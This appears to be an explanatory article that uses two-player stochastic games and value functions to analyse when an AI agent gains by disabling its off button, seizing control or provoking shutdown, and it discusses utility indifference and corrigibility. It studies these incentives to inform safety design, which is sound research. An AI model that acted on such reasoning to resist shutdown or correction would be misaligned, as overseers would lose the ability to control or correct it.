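# Analysing an AI Agent's Self-Preservation Incentives with Value Functions in Two-Player Stochastic Games

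## Stochastic games, values and the incentive to avoid shutdown

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of players who act repeatedly in a world whose state changes partly by chance and partly through their actions. Since the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have used such games to study whether an AI agent would gain anything by stopping a human from switching it off. The analyst models the agent and the human as two players, calculates the reward the agent can expect from each course of action, and compares resisting shutdown with leaving it possible. In some of these models, such as the off-switch game, the agent is also unsure what the human wants.

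### The informal argument

An agent cannot pursue most goals while it is switched off. Suppose a company uses an agent to keep a warehouse stocked, and the agent picks whatever actions lead to the fullest shelves. If someone switches it off on Tuesday, the shelves will probably be emptier on Friday than if it had kept working. So if the agent can prevent the shutdown with little effort, doing so scores higher by its own measure, even though nobody told it to stay on. The same reasoning applies to an agent that proves theorems or makes profits, which is why people who worry about this incentive expect it in agents with very different goals.

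The argument depends heavily on the words "most" and "cheaply", though. An agent that has finished its task loses nothing by being shut down. If a better machine would take over the shelves, the agent does better by its own measure by allowing the handover. Resistance may take effort, fail, or provoke the human into something worse than an ordinary shutdown. An agent that gives little weight to next year also has little reason to avoid being shut down then. Whether the argument holds for a particular agent depends on how large these quantities are, and a stochastic game can represent each of them.

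### The parts of the game

Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, define a two-player stochastic game by seven items. With an agent and a human as the players, they are:

- S, a finite set of states. A state describes the situation as far as it matters: "running, button works" might be one state and "off" another.
- A and H, the finite sets of actions open to the agent and to the human.
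- P(s′ | s, a, h), the transition probability: the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent does a and the human does h in state s.
- r_A(s, a, h) and r_H(s, a, h), the reward functions, which give what the agent and the human each receive in that period.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each period of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

In each period, both players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then collect their rewards, and the game moves at random to the next state. To model players who take turns, the analyst gives only one of them a real choice in each state. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, call such games turn-based. This form suits many shutdown problems, because the agent decides whether to tamper and the human then reacts.

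The discount factor γ affects how much an agent loses by being shut down, because the whole loss lies in the future. A reward of 1 in every period forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 at γ = 0.9, and 100 at γ = 0.99. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, interpret γ as the probability that the game continues for another period, which they find convenient for machines, which can break down at any moment. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, gives each player a separate discount factor, so an agent can be more patient than the human it works for.

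### Policies and values

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written π_A(a | s) for the agent and π_H(h | s) for the human. It may put all its probability on the best action or, as under the softmax and power-law rules, give some to worse actions. These policies depend only on the current state.

Fix both policies, and every state has a value for the agent, the discounted reward it can expect from there on:

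V_A(s) = E[ r_A(s₀, a₀, h₀) + γ r_A(s₁, a₁, h₁) + γ² r_A(s₂, a₂, h₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q-value Q_A(s, a) is the same expectation with one change: the agent takes action a first and returns to its policy afterwards. The human's policy stays as it was. Two lines connect the quantities:

Q_A(s, a) = Σ_h π_H(h | s) [ r_A(s, a, h) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, h) V_A(s′) ]

V_A(s) = Σ_a π_A(a | s) Q_A(s, a)

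Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. V_A appears on both sides, but for fixed policies this is a system of linear equations, one per state, which Fink proved has exactly one solution.

In a simple example, the warehouse agent shelves one crate per period and receives a reward of 1 for it. At the end of each period, the human switches it off permanently with probability 0.1, and the off state has a value of 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of running is V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0), so V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Without the risk of shutdown, V would be 10.

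### When one player's policy is fixed

The human in that example had no choices to make. She pressed the button one time in ten whatever the agent did, and from the agent's side she might as well have been the weather. This works for any fixed human policy. Average over the human's actions,

r(s, a) = Σ_h π_H(h | s) r_A(s, a, h)

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_h π_H(h | s) P(s′ | s, a, h)

and what remains is a Markov decision process, a decision problem with states, chance and a single decision-maker. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation about their own two-player game, and it holds in both directions, so a fixed agent policy leaves the human with a one-player problem too. The best value that the remaining player can reach satisfies

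V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

and a policy that picks one definite action in each state is enough to reach it.

A given human is one whom the analyst models with fixed action probabilities for each state. She can behave differently in different states, for example by calling an engineer whenever she finds the button disconnected, but she cannot change her policy in response to a change in the agent's policy. This sometimes describes an operator following a rulebook well, but a human who thinks ahead about what the agent will do needs a different treatment.

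### Backward induction and empty threats

In a game with three moves, the human first starts the agent or leaves it off. If she starts it, the agent either leaves the server room door open or locks it. If the door is open, she switches the agent off as planned once the job is finished. If she finds the door locked, she can let the agent keep running or cut the power to the whole building. The payoffs are totals, so they need no discounting.

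| Course of play | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human leaves the agent off | 0 | 0 |
| Agent starts, door stays open | 3 | 2 |
| Agent starts and locks the door, human lets it run | −1 | 4 |
| Agent starts and locks the door, human cuts the power | −5 | −1 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move. If the door is locked, the human lets the agent run, because that gives the human −1 rather than −5. One move earlier, the agent can foresee this, so it locks the door and gets 4 rather than the 2 it would get by leaving it open. At the start, the human can foresee both moves and leaves the agent off, which gives the human 0 rather than −1. Both players get 0, although both would have done better if the agent had finished the job with the door open.

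Suppose the human announces beforehand that she will cut the power if the agent locks the door. An agent that believes her expects 2 from leaving the door open and −1 from locking it, so it leaves the door open, and she starts the agent and collects 3. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat she would not carry out, because once the door was locked, cutting the power would leave her 4 worse off than doing nothing.

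Subgame perfection rules out such threats. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Backward induction finds these equilibria because it solves each subgame before the moves that lead to it. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, requiring subgame perfection can hurt the player who would have liked to make a threat. Here the human gets 0 instead of 3. She could do better by installing a breaker that cuts the power automatically when the door locks, but that would be a different game because she would no longer have the last move.

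Empty threats also occur in games without a last move. In an example from Burkov and Chaib-draa, two players cooperate or defect in every period. Each gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets −1. If both defect, Player 1 gets 0 and Player 2 gets −2. Each player's strategy is to cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient. But once Player 1 has defected, carrying out the punishment gives Player 2 −2 per period, while cooperating with the defector gives −1, so Player 2 is better off not carrying out the threat.

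### Markov perfect equilibrium

Many shutdown problems have no fixed end date, so there is no last move to start from. Jin and colleagues note that the step-by-step method for finite games breaks down when the horizon is infinite. The remedy is to impose the condition on all states at once. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, define a Markov perfect equilibrium as a set of policies, each depending only on the current state, such that no player can raise its value in any state by switching policy alone. For the agent,

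V_A(s; π_A, π_H) ≥ V_A(s; π̃_A, π_H) for every state s and every alternative policy π̃_A,

and the human's values satisfy the matching condition. The words "every state" exclude the empty threat. A state in which the agent has locked the door counts even if the agent never locks it, and the human's policy has to be her best one there as well. Nor would a policy with a longer memory help a player who wants to deviate: against an opponent whose policy depends only on the state, the player faces a Markov decision process, and in those a state-based policy already reaches the maximum.

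A policy that depends only on the current state cannot respond to past actions unless the state records them. The game of cooperation and defection has only one state, so such a policy cannot punish a player for defecting. In a shutdown problem, the state must record whether the agent has tampered with its button if the human is to respond to it later.

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model and showed that such equilibria always exist for two players with exactly opposed rewards (zero-sum games). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his the first general dynamic model of a game. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, Shapley assumed a non-zero chance that play ends at every step instead of discounting, and his games always have a value and optimal policies that depend only on the state. He also gave a way to compute the value. As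 Ozdaglar and colleagues explain it, one treats the present period as the last, solves that single-period game in each state, uses the results as the future values for the period before, and repeats. In the discounted version, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

Opposed rewards describe most agents and their operators poorly, because both would usually like the job done. Two 1964 papers in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal addressed the general case. Fink proved that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players with discounted payoffs and finitely many states, however their rewards are related. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allowed infinitely many actions and used a positive chance of stopping instead of discounting. He described his proof as closely related to Fink's. Both used fixed-point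 theorems, mapping each set of policies to the best responses against it and showing that some set of policies is among its own best responses. Such a proof guarantees that an equilibrium exists, possibly one in which players randomise, but there may be more than one.

### The incentive as a difference of values

The self-preservation incentive is the value to the agent of resisting shutdown minus the value of leaving shutdown possible. For a single action in state s it is

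Q_A(s, resist) − Q_A(s, leave)

An analyst can also compare whole policies, one that resists shutdown and one that never does, and this can give quite a different number from comparing actions at a single step. If the warehouse agent can disable the button immediately and without losing any reward, disabling it now has a value of 10 and never disabling it has a value of 5.26, so the policies differ by 4.74. But leaving the button alone today and disabling it tomorrow has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. If the agent would otherwise disable the button tomorrow, its incentive to disable it today is only 10 − 9.1 = 0.9.

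In the game with the locked door, the agent's incentive to lock is 4 − 2 = 2 when the human would let it run, and −1 − 2 = −3 when a breaker would cut the power. The agent's payoffs are the same in both cases, but the sign of the incentive changes because different things happen after the door locks. A penalty for resisting can also change the sign. If fitting the lock lowers the agent's payoff by 3, the incentive falls to −1, the door stays open, and the human, foreseeing this, starts the agent after all. The agent then gets 2 instead of 0, so it is better off with the penalty than without it.

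The incentive is therefore a property of the whole game rather than a drive inside the agent. It depends on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the human's policy as much as on r_A, and r_A need not include a term for survival. If we reverse the warehouse agent's reward, so that it receives −1 for each period it runs and 0 when it is off, the difference between the two policies becomes −4.74, so the agent does better with a working button.

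An analyst could build in a drive to stay on by adding a bonus to r_A for every period in which the agent is on. In the plain warehouse example, the bonus would be hard to tell from the reward for shelving crates, because the agent earns its 1 exactly when it is running. The two can be distinguished if a replacement takes over after the shutdown and shelves crates at the same rate. If r_A counts crates no matter who shelves them, being off is worth 10, the same as running, so the incentive to disable the button is zero. Adding the bonus would make it positive.

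## Writing the game down

Adding a replacement for the warehouse agent changed only what happens after shutdown, yet it removed the incentive to disable the button. A shutdown model involves several such choices, and each can determine whether the incentive is positive or negative before anyone solves an equation. These choices are easiest to see in a very small game.

### The button game

An agent is running and has an off button. In each period it either waits or permanently disables the button, which reduces its payoff by c. If the button still works, the human then presses it with probability p, which turns the agent off from the next period onwards. The agent earns r in every period in which it runs and 0 once it is off.

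| State | Agent's action | Agent's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Wait | r | Off with probability p, otherwise live |
| Live | Disable | r − c | Disabled |
| Disabled | None | r | Disabled |
| Off | None | 0 | Off |

The standard numbers are r = 1, γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and c = 2. Disabling the button is then worth 10r before the cost, and never disabling it is worth about 5.26r, as in the warehouse. The agent gains about 4.74r − c = 2.74 by disabling the button, so it resists.

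*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies nearly the same game, except that its agent earns nothing in the period when it takes control. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, this lowers the highest cost at which resistance is worthwhile from 4.74 to 3.74. If resistance costs 4, the agent in the button game disables the button, but Saklakov's agent does not.

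### End, pause or modification

The off state in the button game is absorbing, which means that the game never leaves it. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* represents the end of any task this way, as a state that leads only to itself and yields only rewards of zero. The chapter does this for convenience, so that one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that do not. But modelling shutdown this way assumes that the agent never comes back and that nothing that happens afterwards affects its total reward.

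Suppose instead that the human switches the agent back on with probability 0.5 in each period, so that a shutdown lasts two periods on average. Never disabling the button is now worth 8.59 instead of 5.26. Disabling it would gain only 1.41, which is less than the penalty of 2, so the agent leaves the button alone.

That result assumes that the agent's total reward includes what it earns after the restart. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, but acknowledges that in deployment, shutdown ends one run and humans can then start another. If the agent's total stops at the end of the run, the agent has the same incentives as if shutdown were permanent, even though the operator sees it as a pause. The type of reward can also make restarts unattractive. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*,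 cites experiments in which agents that learned from curiosity avoided dying in video games, even where death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar.

A human may also press the button to change the agent's goal. The usual assumption is that the agent judges the future by its present reward function. By that measure, the original agent achieves 1 per period and the modified agent achieves m. At the standard numbers, the agent leaves the button alone if m is above about 0.58. If m is 0, the modification is as bad as a permanent shutdown. If the modified agent works directly against the old goal, with m = −1, the gain from disabling the button rises to 9.47 before the cost, twice the gain when the button causes a permanent shutdown.

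The button press and the agent's shutdown are also separate events. In between, Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) has the agent decide whether to obey the instruction. The button game leaves out this decision, so its agent can resist only before the button is pressed.

### The reward's zero point

A reward of 0 after shutdown may look like the absence of an assumption, but it is a level on the same scale as r. Write z for the agent's reward per period while it is off. Never disabling is then worth 5.26r + 4.74z, and the gain from disabling is

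4.74 (r − z) − c

So only the difference between running and being off, r − z, matters. With c = 2, the agent resists if r − z is more than about 0.42.

With r = −1 and z = 0, as in the reversed warehouse example, the gain is −6.74 once the cost is included. When the off state is fixed at 0, every negative r favours shutdown. Saklakov sets aside reward functions that do this as unnatural, but negative rewards are common. Sutton and Barto mention that a robot learning to escape from a maze often receives −1 for each step until it is out. If shutdown gives a reward of 0 from then on, switching the robot off inside the maze ends its penalties just as escaping does.

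Suppose an engineer adds 2 to every running reward to avoid negative numbers, so that r goes from −1 to 1. The gain from disabling rises from −6.74 to 2.74, and an agent that preferred shutdown now resists it. If she also adds 2 to the off state, r − z is still −1 and the gain stays at −6.74. Every course of play then receives an extra 2 per period forever, worth 20 in total, so the addition cannot affect which option is best. When only the running states receive the constant, an agent that stays on longer collects it more often.

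Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found this reversal in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities in AIXI's model of the world can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues read the missing part as the chance that the agent dies, and proved that, for an agent maximising value, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. A version of the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are all negative. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The 0 came from the mathematics and was not a deliberate choice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural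 to read the missing probability as ignorance. They add that reading it as death requires assigning a utility to histories that stop, which amounts to choosing z openly.

The zero point also causes problems in working software. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined algorithms that imitate an expert by rewarding the agent when a classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Many of these algorithms implicitly give the state after the end of a task a reward of 0. One common reward formula is always positive, so the agent gains by delaying the end. In a three-state example, the expert walks straight to the goal, but a path that doubles back once scores higher, even though the backward step earns almost nothing. Another formula is always negative, which pushes agents to finish early. Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the final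 state too. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes two tests for this problem with the same three states, one with all rewards at +1 and the other with all at −1. The same arithmetic applies to shutdown, although no human presses a button in these tasks.

Learning rewards from human preferences does not necessarily fix the zero point either. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a learned function that fits the preference data equally well if any constant is added to it. If someone uses that function as a reward, the constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable. Setting the reward to 0 after the task ends removes the ambiguity, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) warns that 0 may be wrong, for instance if ending one task frees the agent to earn rewards on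 another.

Some designers would choose z deliberately. Under Armstrong's utility indifference, an agent that shuts down receives the payoff it would have expected had it kept running. In the button game this means z = r, so the gain from disabling the button is −c. The agent then leaves the button alone only because c is positive, and Carey objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that avoiding a button may have no drawback. If disabling the button saved a little electricity, the agent would do it. Martin and colleagues, and also Conitzer, consider going further and making shutdown attractive, so that an agent that becomes dangerously capable switches itself off. Conitzer warns that such an agent might do damage in the process, for example by creating other AI systems to make sure that it stays off.

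That proposal requires the agent to be able to press its own button, which it cannot do in the button game. A theorem by Thornley, discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), covers agents that can press the button, leave it, or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers some outcome it predicts without a press to some outcome it predicts with one, it reliably prevents the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it presses the button. The theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent to manipulating the button itself. In the button game, c breaks that indifference, so when r is up to 0.42 above z, the agent would rather keep running but does not resist.

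### Who moves, and when

In the button game, the agent moves before the human, so it can always disable the button in time. If both move at once and a press in that period still counts, disabling is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 before subtracting the reward the agent gives up to do it. The most reward worth giving up then falls from 4.74 to 3.84.

The order matters more when the human's action is a decision rather than a fixed probability. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Let U be the value of the action and 0 the value of being off. If the human allows the action with a fixed probability q, independent of U, waiting is worth qU. The robot can get the larger of U and 0 by deciding for itself, which is never less than qU. So modelling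 the human's choice as a fixed probability rules out any positive reason for the robot to wait.

Saklakov models the human in both ways. He computes the incentive with a fixed p, then uses it in a game where the human chooses whether to trust the agent or strike first, and the agent chooses whether to cooperate or fight. He concludes that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists when the incentive is zero or more. However, he computed that incentive for a human who presses with a fixed probability, while the human in this game chooses whether to strike. Saklakov acknowledges that expecting an attack would in effect raise p.

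### What the players see and what they share

In the button game, the human does nothing once the button is disabled. If she instead noticed the tampering and cut the power with probability 0.1 per period, the agent's value would be 5.26 whether the button was live or disabled, so the agent would lose 2 in reward by disabling it and gain nothing. But she can respond this way only if she can observe the game's state in the model.

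Missing information can also produce resistance between players who want exactly the same thing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a human who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players receive the same payoff:

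| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code gives 0. If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The players do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Even though the human is perfectly rational, the best joint plan has the assistant bypass her half the time. Giving her more information does not reliably fix this, because Garber and colleagues found other games in which a better-informed human leads the assistant to defer less.

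Shared payoffs can still remove the incentive if the human presses for good reasons. Suppose that in each period the agent develops a fault with probability 0.1, after which running would give both players −1 per period, and that the human presses exactly when this happens. The agent cannot switch itself off. Its value is still 5.26 with the button live, but only 0.53 with the button disabled, before subtracting the cost of disabling, so the gain from disabling is −6.74. If the agent's own reward stays at 1 after the fault, perhaps because it is rewarded for each crate whether or not the crate arrives broken, the gain is 2.74 again, even though the human presses just as often.

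A modeller can also write the agreement between the players' goals into the payoffs. Saklakov represents an aligned agent, one whose goals fit those of humans, by making c larger than anything the agent could gain from taking control. The proof that such an agent never takes control is correct, but the result follows directly from this assumption.

### Promises and the state

Suppose the human promises never to press the button again if the agent leaves it alone for a trial of two periods. Waiting through the trial is worth 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 0.81 × 10) = 8.37, and disabling the button immediately is worth 8, so the agent waits. If the trial lasts three periods, waiting is worth 7.78, so the agent disables the button immediately.

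With only the three states in the table above, the game cannot track how much of the trial has passed, so the human presses as often as before, waiting is worth 5.26, and the promise has no effect. Adding states for the trial makes the promise possible, but she may still break it. If she would rather press after the trial, her promise is no more credible than her threat in the game with the locked door, unless the analyst has her remove the button when the trial ends.

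### A checklist for published models

Garber and colleagues state their main assumptions right after defining their game: common payoffs, no penalty for consulting the human, rules that both players know, and finite sets of states and observations. A reader can look for the following in any other shutdown model.

- **After shutdown.** Whether the agent can return, whether it returns with the same goal, and whether later rewards count in its total.
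- **Zero point.** What the agent receives while off, and whether the result survives adding a constant to the running rewards alone.
- **Actions.** Whether the agent can press the button or ignore a press as well as disable it, and whether resistance can fail. Saklakov assumes that it always succeeds.
- **Timing.** Who moves first, whether a press in the same period still counts, and whether the agent earns its reward while resisting.
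- **The human.** Whether she follows fixed probabilities or responds to the agent, and whether her presses have anything to do with shutdown being a good idea.
- **Observations.** What each player knows that the other does not, and whether the human can detect tampering.
- **Payoffs.** Whether the players share them, and whether a penalty for resisting already guarantees the conclusion.
- **Cost of asking.** Whether consulting the human is free. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the off-switch game need this.
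- **Memory.** Which past actions and promises the state records, and whether the players can still go back on them.
- **Length.** Whether the players meet once or repeatedly, and how heavily the agent discounts the future.

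## Computing the incentive when the human's behaviour is given

The human's behaviour in the button game is given, so the analyst can solve the game by hand as a single-agent problem, starting with the states where no decisions remain.

### Solving the button game

The off state is worth 0 and the disabled state r/(1 − γ) = 10. Disabling the button gives the agent r − c now and the disabled state afterwards:

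Q(disable) = r − c + γ × r/(1 − γ) = r/(1 − γ) − c = 10 − 2 = 8

The value of never disabling the button follows from the same equation as in the warehouse:

V(never) = r + γ(1 − p) V(never), so V(never) = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) = 1/0.19 = 5.26

Disabling the button now is therefore better than never disabling it. The agent could also wait one period and then disable it, but that is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 7.48, which is less than the 8 from disabling it now. If the button still works after the wait, the agent faces the same choice as before, so waiting longer is even worse. The best policy is to disable the button immediately.

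As in the warehouse, the size of the incentive depends on the comparison. The whole-policy gap, between disabling the button now and never disabling it, is 2.74. The one-step gap, between disabling it now and waiting one period before acting optimally, is 8 − 7.48 = 0.52. Whenever resistance pays,

one-step gap = (1 − γ(1 − p)) × whole-policy gap

The factor, 0.19 here, is always positive, so the two gaps have the same sign. When resisting is no better than waiting, an agent that waits today also waits in every later period, and the two gaps are equal. At c = 6, for example, both are 4 − 5.26 = −1.26.

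The agent can have a lot at stake even when the one-step gap is small. The gap is small here because the agent can still disable the button tomorrow, with only a 10% risk of losing the chance. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a similar example for a method that penalises an agent for changing how much of an auxiliary reward it could collect. The auxiliary reward is 1 for every period the agent is on, and the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within the first two periods. Disabling the switch in the first period is worth only 1 more in auxiliary reward than doing nothing, because the agent could still disable it in the second. Compared with shutdown, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. A penalty based on the one-step comparison would be far too small, so the paper proposes simulating both courses of action several steps ahead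 and comparing where they lead.

### The cost at which resistance stops paying

The agent is indifferent when r/(1 − γ) − c equals r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Solving for c gives the cost threshold:

c* = r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) = γpr / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))]

At the standard numbers this is the familiar 4.74. With r = 1, the threshold moves as follows:

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
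| γ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.83 | 4.74 | 8.18 |
| γ = 0.99 | 49.75 | 90.83 | 98.02 |

Once the risk of shutdown is substantial, the agent's patience affects the threshold more than that risk does. With the other standard values held fixed, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 less than doubles the threshold, while raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 19. Even if the human were certain to press, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would be only 9, because the agent has already earned its reward for the present period.

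The effect of p depends on its size relative to 1 − γ. The risk of shutdown reduces the agent's value by a fraction γp/(1 − γ + γp), which is 47% at the standard numbers. At γ = 0.99, a press probability of 0.01 reduces the value by about half, because the agent gives so much weight to the distant periods in which it will probably be off.

The same equation also gives thresholds for γ and p. With c = 2 and p = 0.1, the agent resists if γ is above 5/6. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, it resists if p is above about 0.028, which means the operator presses the button more than once every 36 periods on average.

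### Saklakov's numbers and assumptions

Saklakov defines the incentive to confront humans as a whole-policy gap, taking control immediately minus never doing so:

Δ = (−C + γr/(1 − γ)) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

C is the cost of the takeover, which also takes up a period without reward. In the paper's main example, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. Never confronting is worth 50.25r and confronting is worth 99r − C, so confronting is better when C is below 48.75r. An agent facing a 1% risk of shutdown per period would therefore give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to remove that risk.

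Saklakov shows that, because of the lost period, the agent confronts only if γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), even when C = 0. This threshold is about 0.91 at p = 0.01. In the button game, an agent that can disable the button without giving up any reward gains by doing so at any γ above 0. Whether short-sighted agents are safe therefore depends partly on whether they can work while they resist.

Saklakov calls an incentive significant if Δ is at least 5% of the value of never confronting, to allow for estimation error. But percentages of values are hard to interpret. In the button game with c = 4, the whole-policy gap is 0.74, or 14% of 5.26. Adding 2 to every reward, including the reward for being off, raises both values by 20 and doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The gap is then only 2.9% of the value of never disabling, so the incentive no longer counts as significant.

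The comparison also assumes that p, C and r stay the same over time. Saklakov acknowledges this in a footnote: if waiting meant that the agent would lose less in a takeover or be more likely to succeed, the choice would no longer be between confronting now and never confronting. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that these quantities would change. An advanced AI might gradually build its own industry in space. As it came to depend less on human infrastructure, its risk of being shut down would fall without a confrontation. But an early takeover would cut it off from factories it still needed. Confrontation could then leave even an agent that wanted to escape human control worse off.

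Potapov argues this without calculations, but the button game shows how it could work. Suppose p is 0.1 today and 0.01 from the next period onwards. Never disabling the button is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 9.17 = 8.43, which is more than 8, so the agent doesn't disable it.

A negative incentive can also be misleading when conditions change over time. Suppose the penalty for disabling the button is 6 today and 2 from tomorrow. Never disabling it is worth 5.26, and disabling it now is worth 1.26 less. But waiting one period and then disabling it is worth 7.48. An analyst who compares only "now" with "never" would miss that the agent cooperates today because the penalty for resisting will be smaller tomorrow.

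### When resistance can fail

Takeover always succeeds in Saklakov's model, as does disabling the button in the button game. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability q and subtracts c from the agent's reward whether or not it succeeds. How this changes the threshold depends on what the human does after a failed attempt.

If she does not notice, the button still works and she presses it as often as before. The agent then gives up c for a probability q of the same improvement, so the threshold is 4.74q. This threshold stays the same if the agent can try again in later periods.

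If she notices a failed attempt and switches the agent off at once, the agent also loses the rewards it would have earned by waiting. The value of an attempt is then r − c + γqr/(1 − γ), or 1 − c + 9q, and the threshold is 9q − 4.26.

| Chance of success | Threshold if failure goes unnoticed | Threshold if failure leads to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 0.9 | 4.26 | 3.84 |
| 0.7 | 3.32 | 2.04 |
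| 0.5 | 2.37 | 0.24 |

If an attempt to disable the button carries a penalty of 2 and has even odds of success, the agent tries when failure goes unnoticed but not when failure leads to shutdown. When failure leads to shutdown, the agent needs a success chance of about 70%, and below 47% it would not try even if the penalty were zero. Making tampering difficult therefore helps much more if someone is watching for failed attempts.

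The same change weakens Saklakov's main example, but only when a takeover is less likely to succeed. If a failed takeover ends in shutdown, a free takeover with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 is worth 99q, where q is the chance of success, so the agent prefers takeover only if q is above about 51%.

### Paying the agent for being switched off

The agent gains by disabling the button because the off state has such a low value to it. Utility indifference makes up the difference by giving the agent extra reward at shutdown. Armstrong (2010) developed the method in *Utility indifference* for an AI whose goals its makers do not fully understand. The makers keep a person ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection, but an AI that values its future would target the detonator first. It would have no reason to do so if it valued destruction and survival equally.

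The method changes the agent's utility only in histories where a chosen event happens. It takes the original utility of such a history, subtracts the average utility when the event happens, and adds the average utility when it does not. Both averages include only histories that were identical up to that point. Armstrong proved that, with this change, the agent's decisions before the event do not depend on the event's probability.

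In the button game, the event is a press and the correction is a payment F on entering the off state. Waiting forever is worth

V(wait) = (r + γpF) / (1 − γ(1 − p)) = 5.26 + 0.474F

When F is 10, which is the value of running forever, waiting is worth 10 and disabling the button is worth 8, so the agent leaves the button alone. The press probability p doesn't affect this choice, because waiting is worth 10 for any p when F = r/(1 − γ).

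When calculating the payment for shutting down, the value of continuing has to include the payments the agent may receive later, which brings it to 10. Without those later payments, an agent with a working button expects 5.26. If it is paid only 5.26 for shutting down, waiting is worth 7.76, so the agent still disables the button.

Giving the agent too large a reward when the human presses the button causes the opposite problem. For example, suppose the agent has one more action, which is to misbehave so badly that the human is certain to press the button. This action reduces the agent's reward by 2, as disabling the button does, so its value is 1 − 2 + 0.9F.

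| Payment F | Wait | Disable | Provoke a press | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 8 | −1 | Disable |
| 5 | 7.63 | 8 | 3.5 | Disable |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | Wait |
| 15 | 12.37 | 8 | 12.5 | Provoke |
| 20 | 14.74 | 8 | 17 | Provoke |

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved both halves of this pattern in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Even if an action reduces the agent's utility in other ways, it becomes worthwhile when it makes a press less likely and the payoff for shutting down is low enough. It also becomes worthwhile when it makes a press more likely and that payoff is high enough. They warn that an agent with a high enough shutdown payoff might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press the button.

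With both costs at 2, the agent waits for any payment between about 5.78 and 14.69. Soares and colleagues note that the payment can be less exact when manipulation has a high cost. As the costs fall to zero, the range shrinks to the single value 10.

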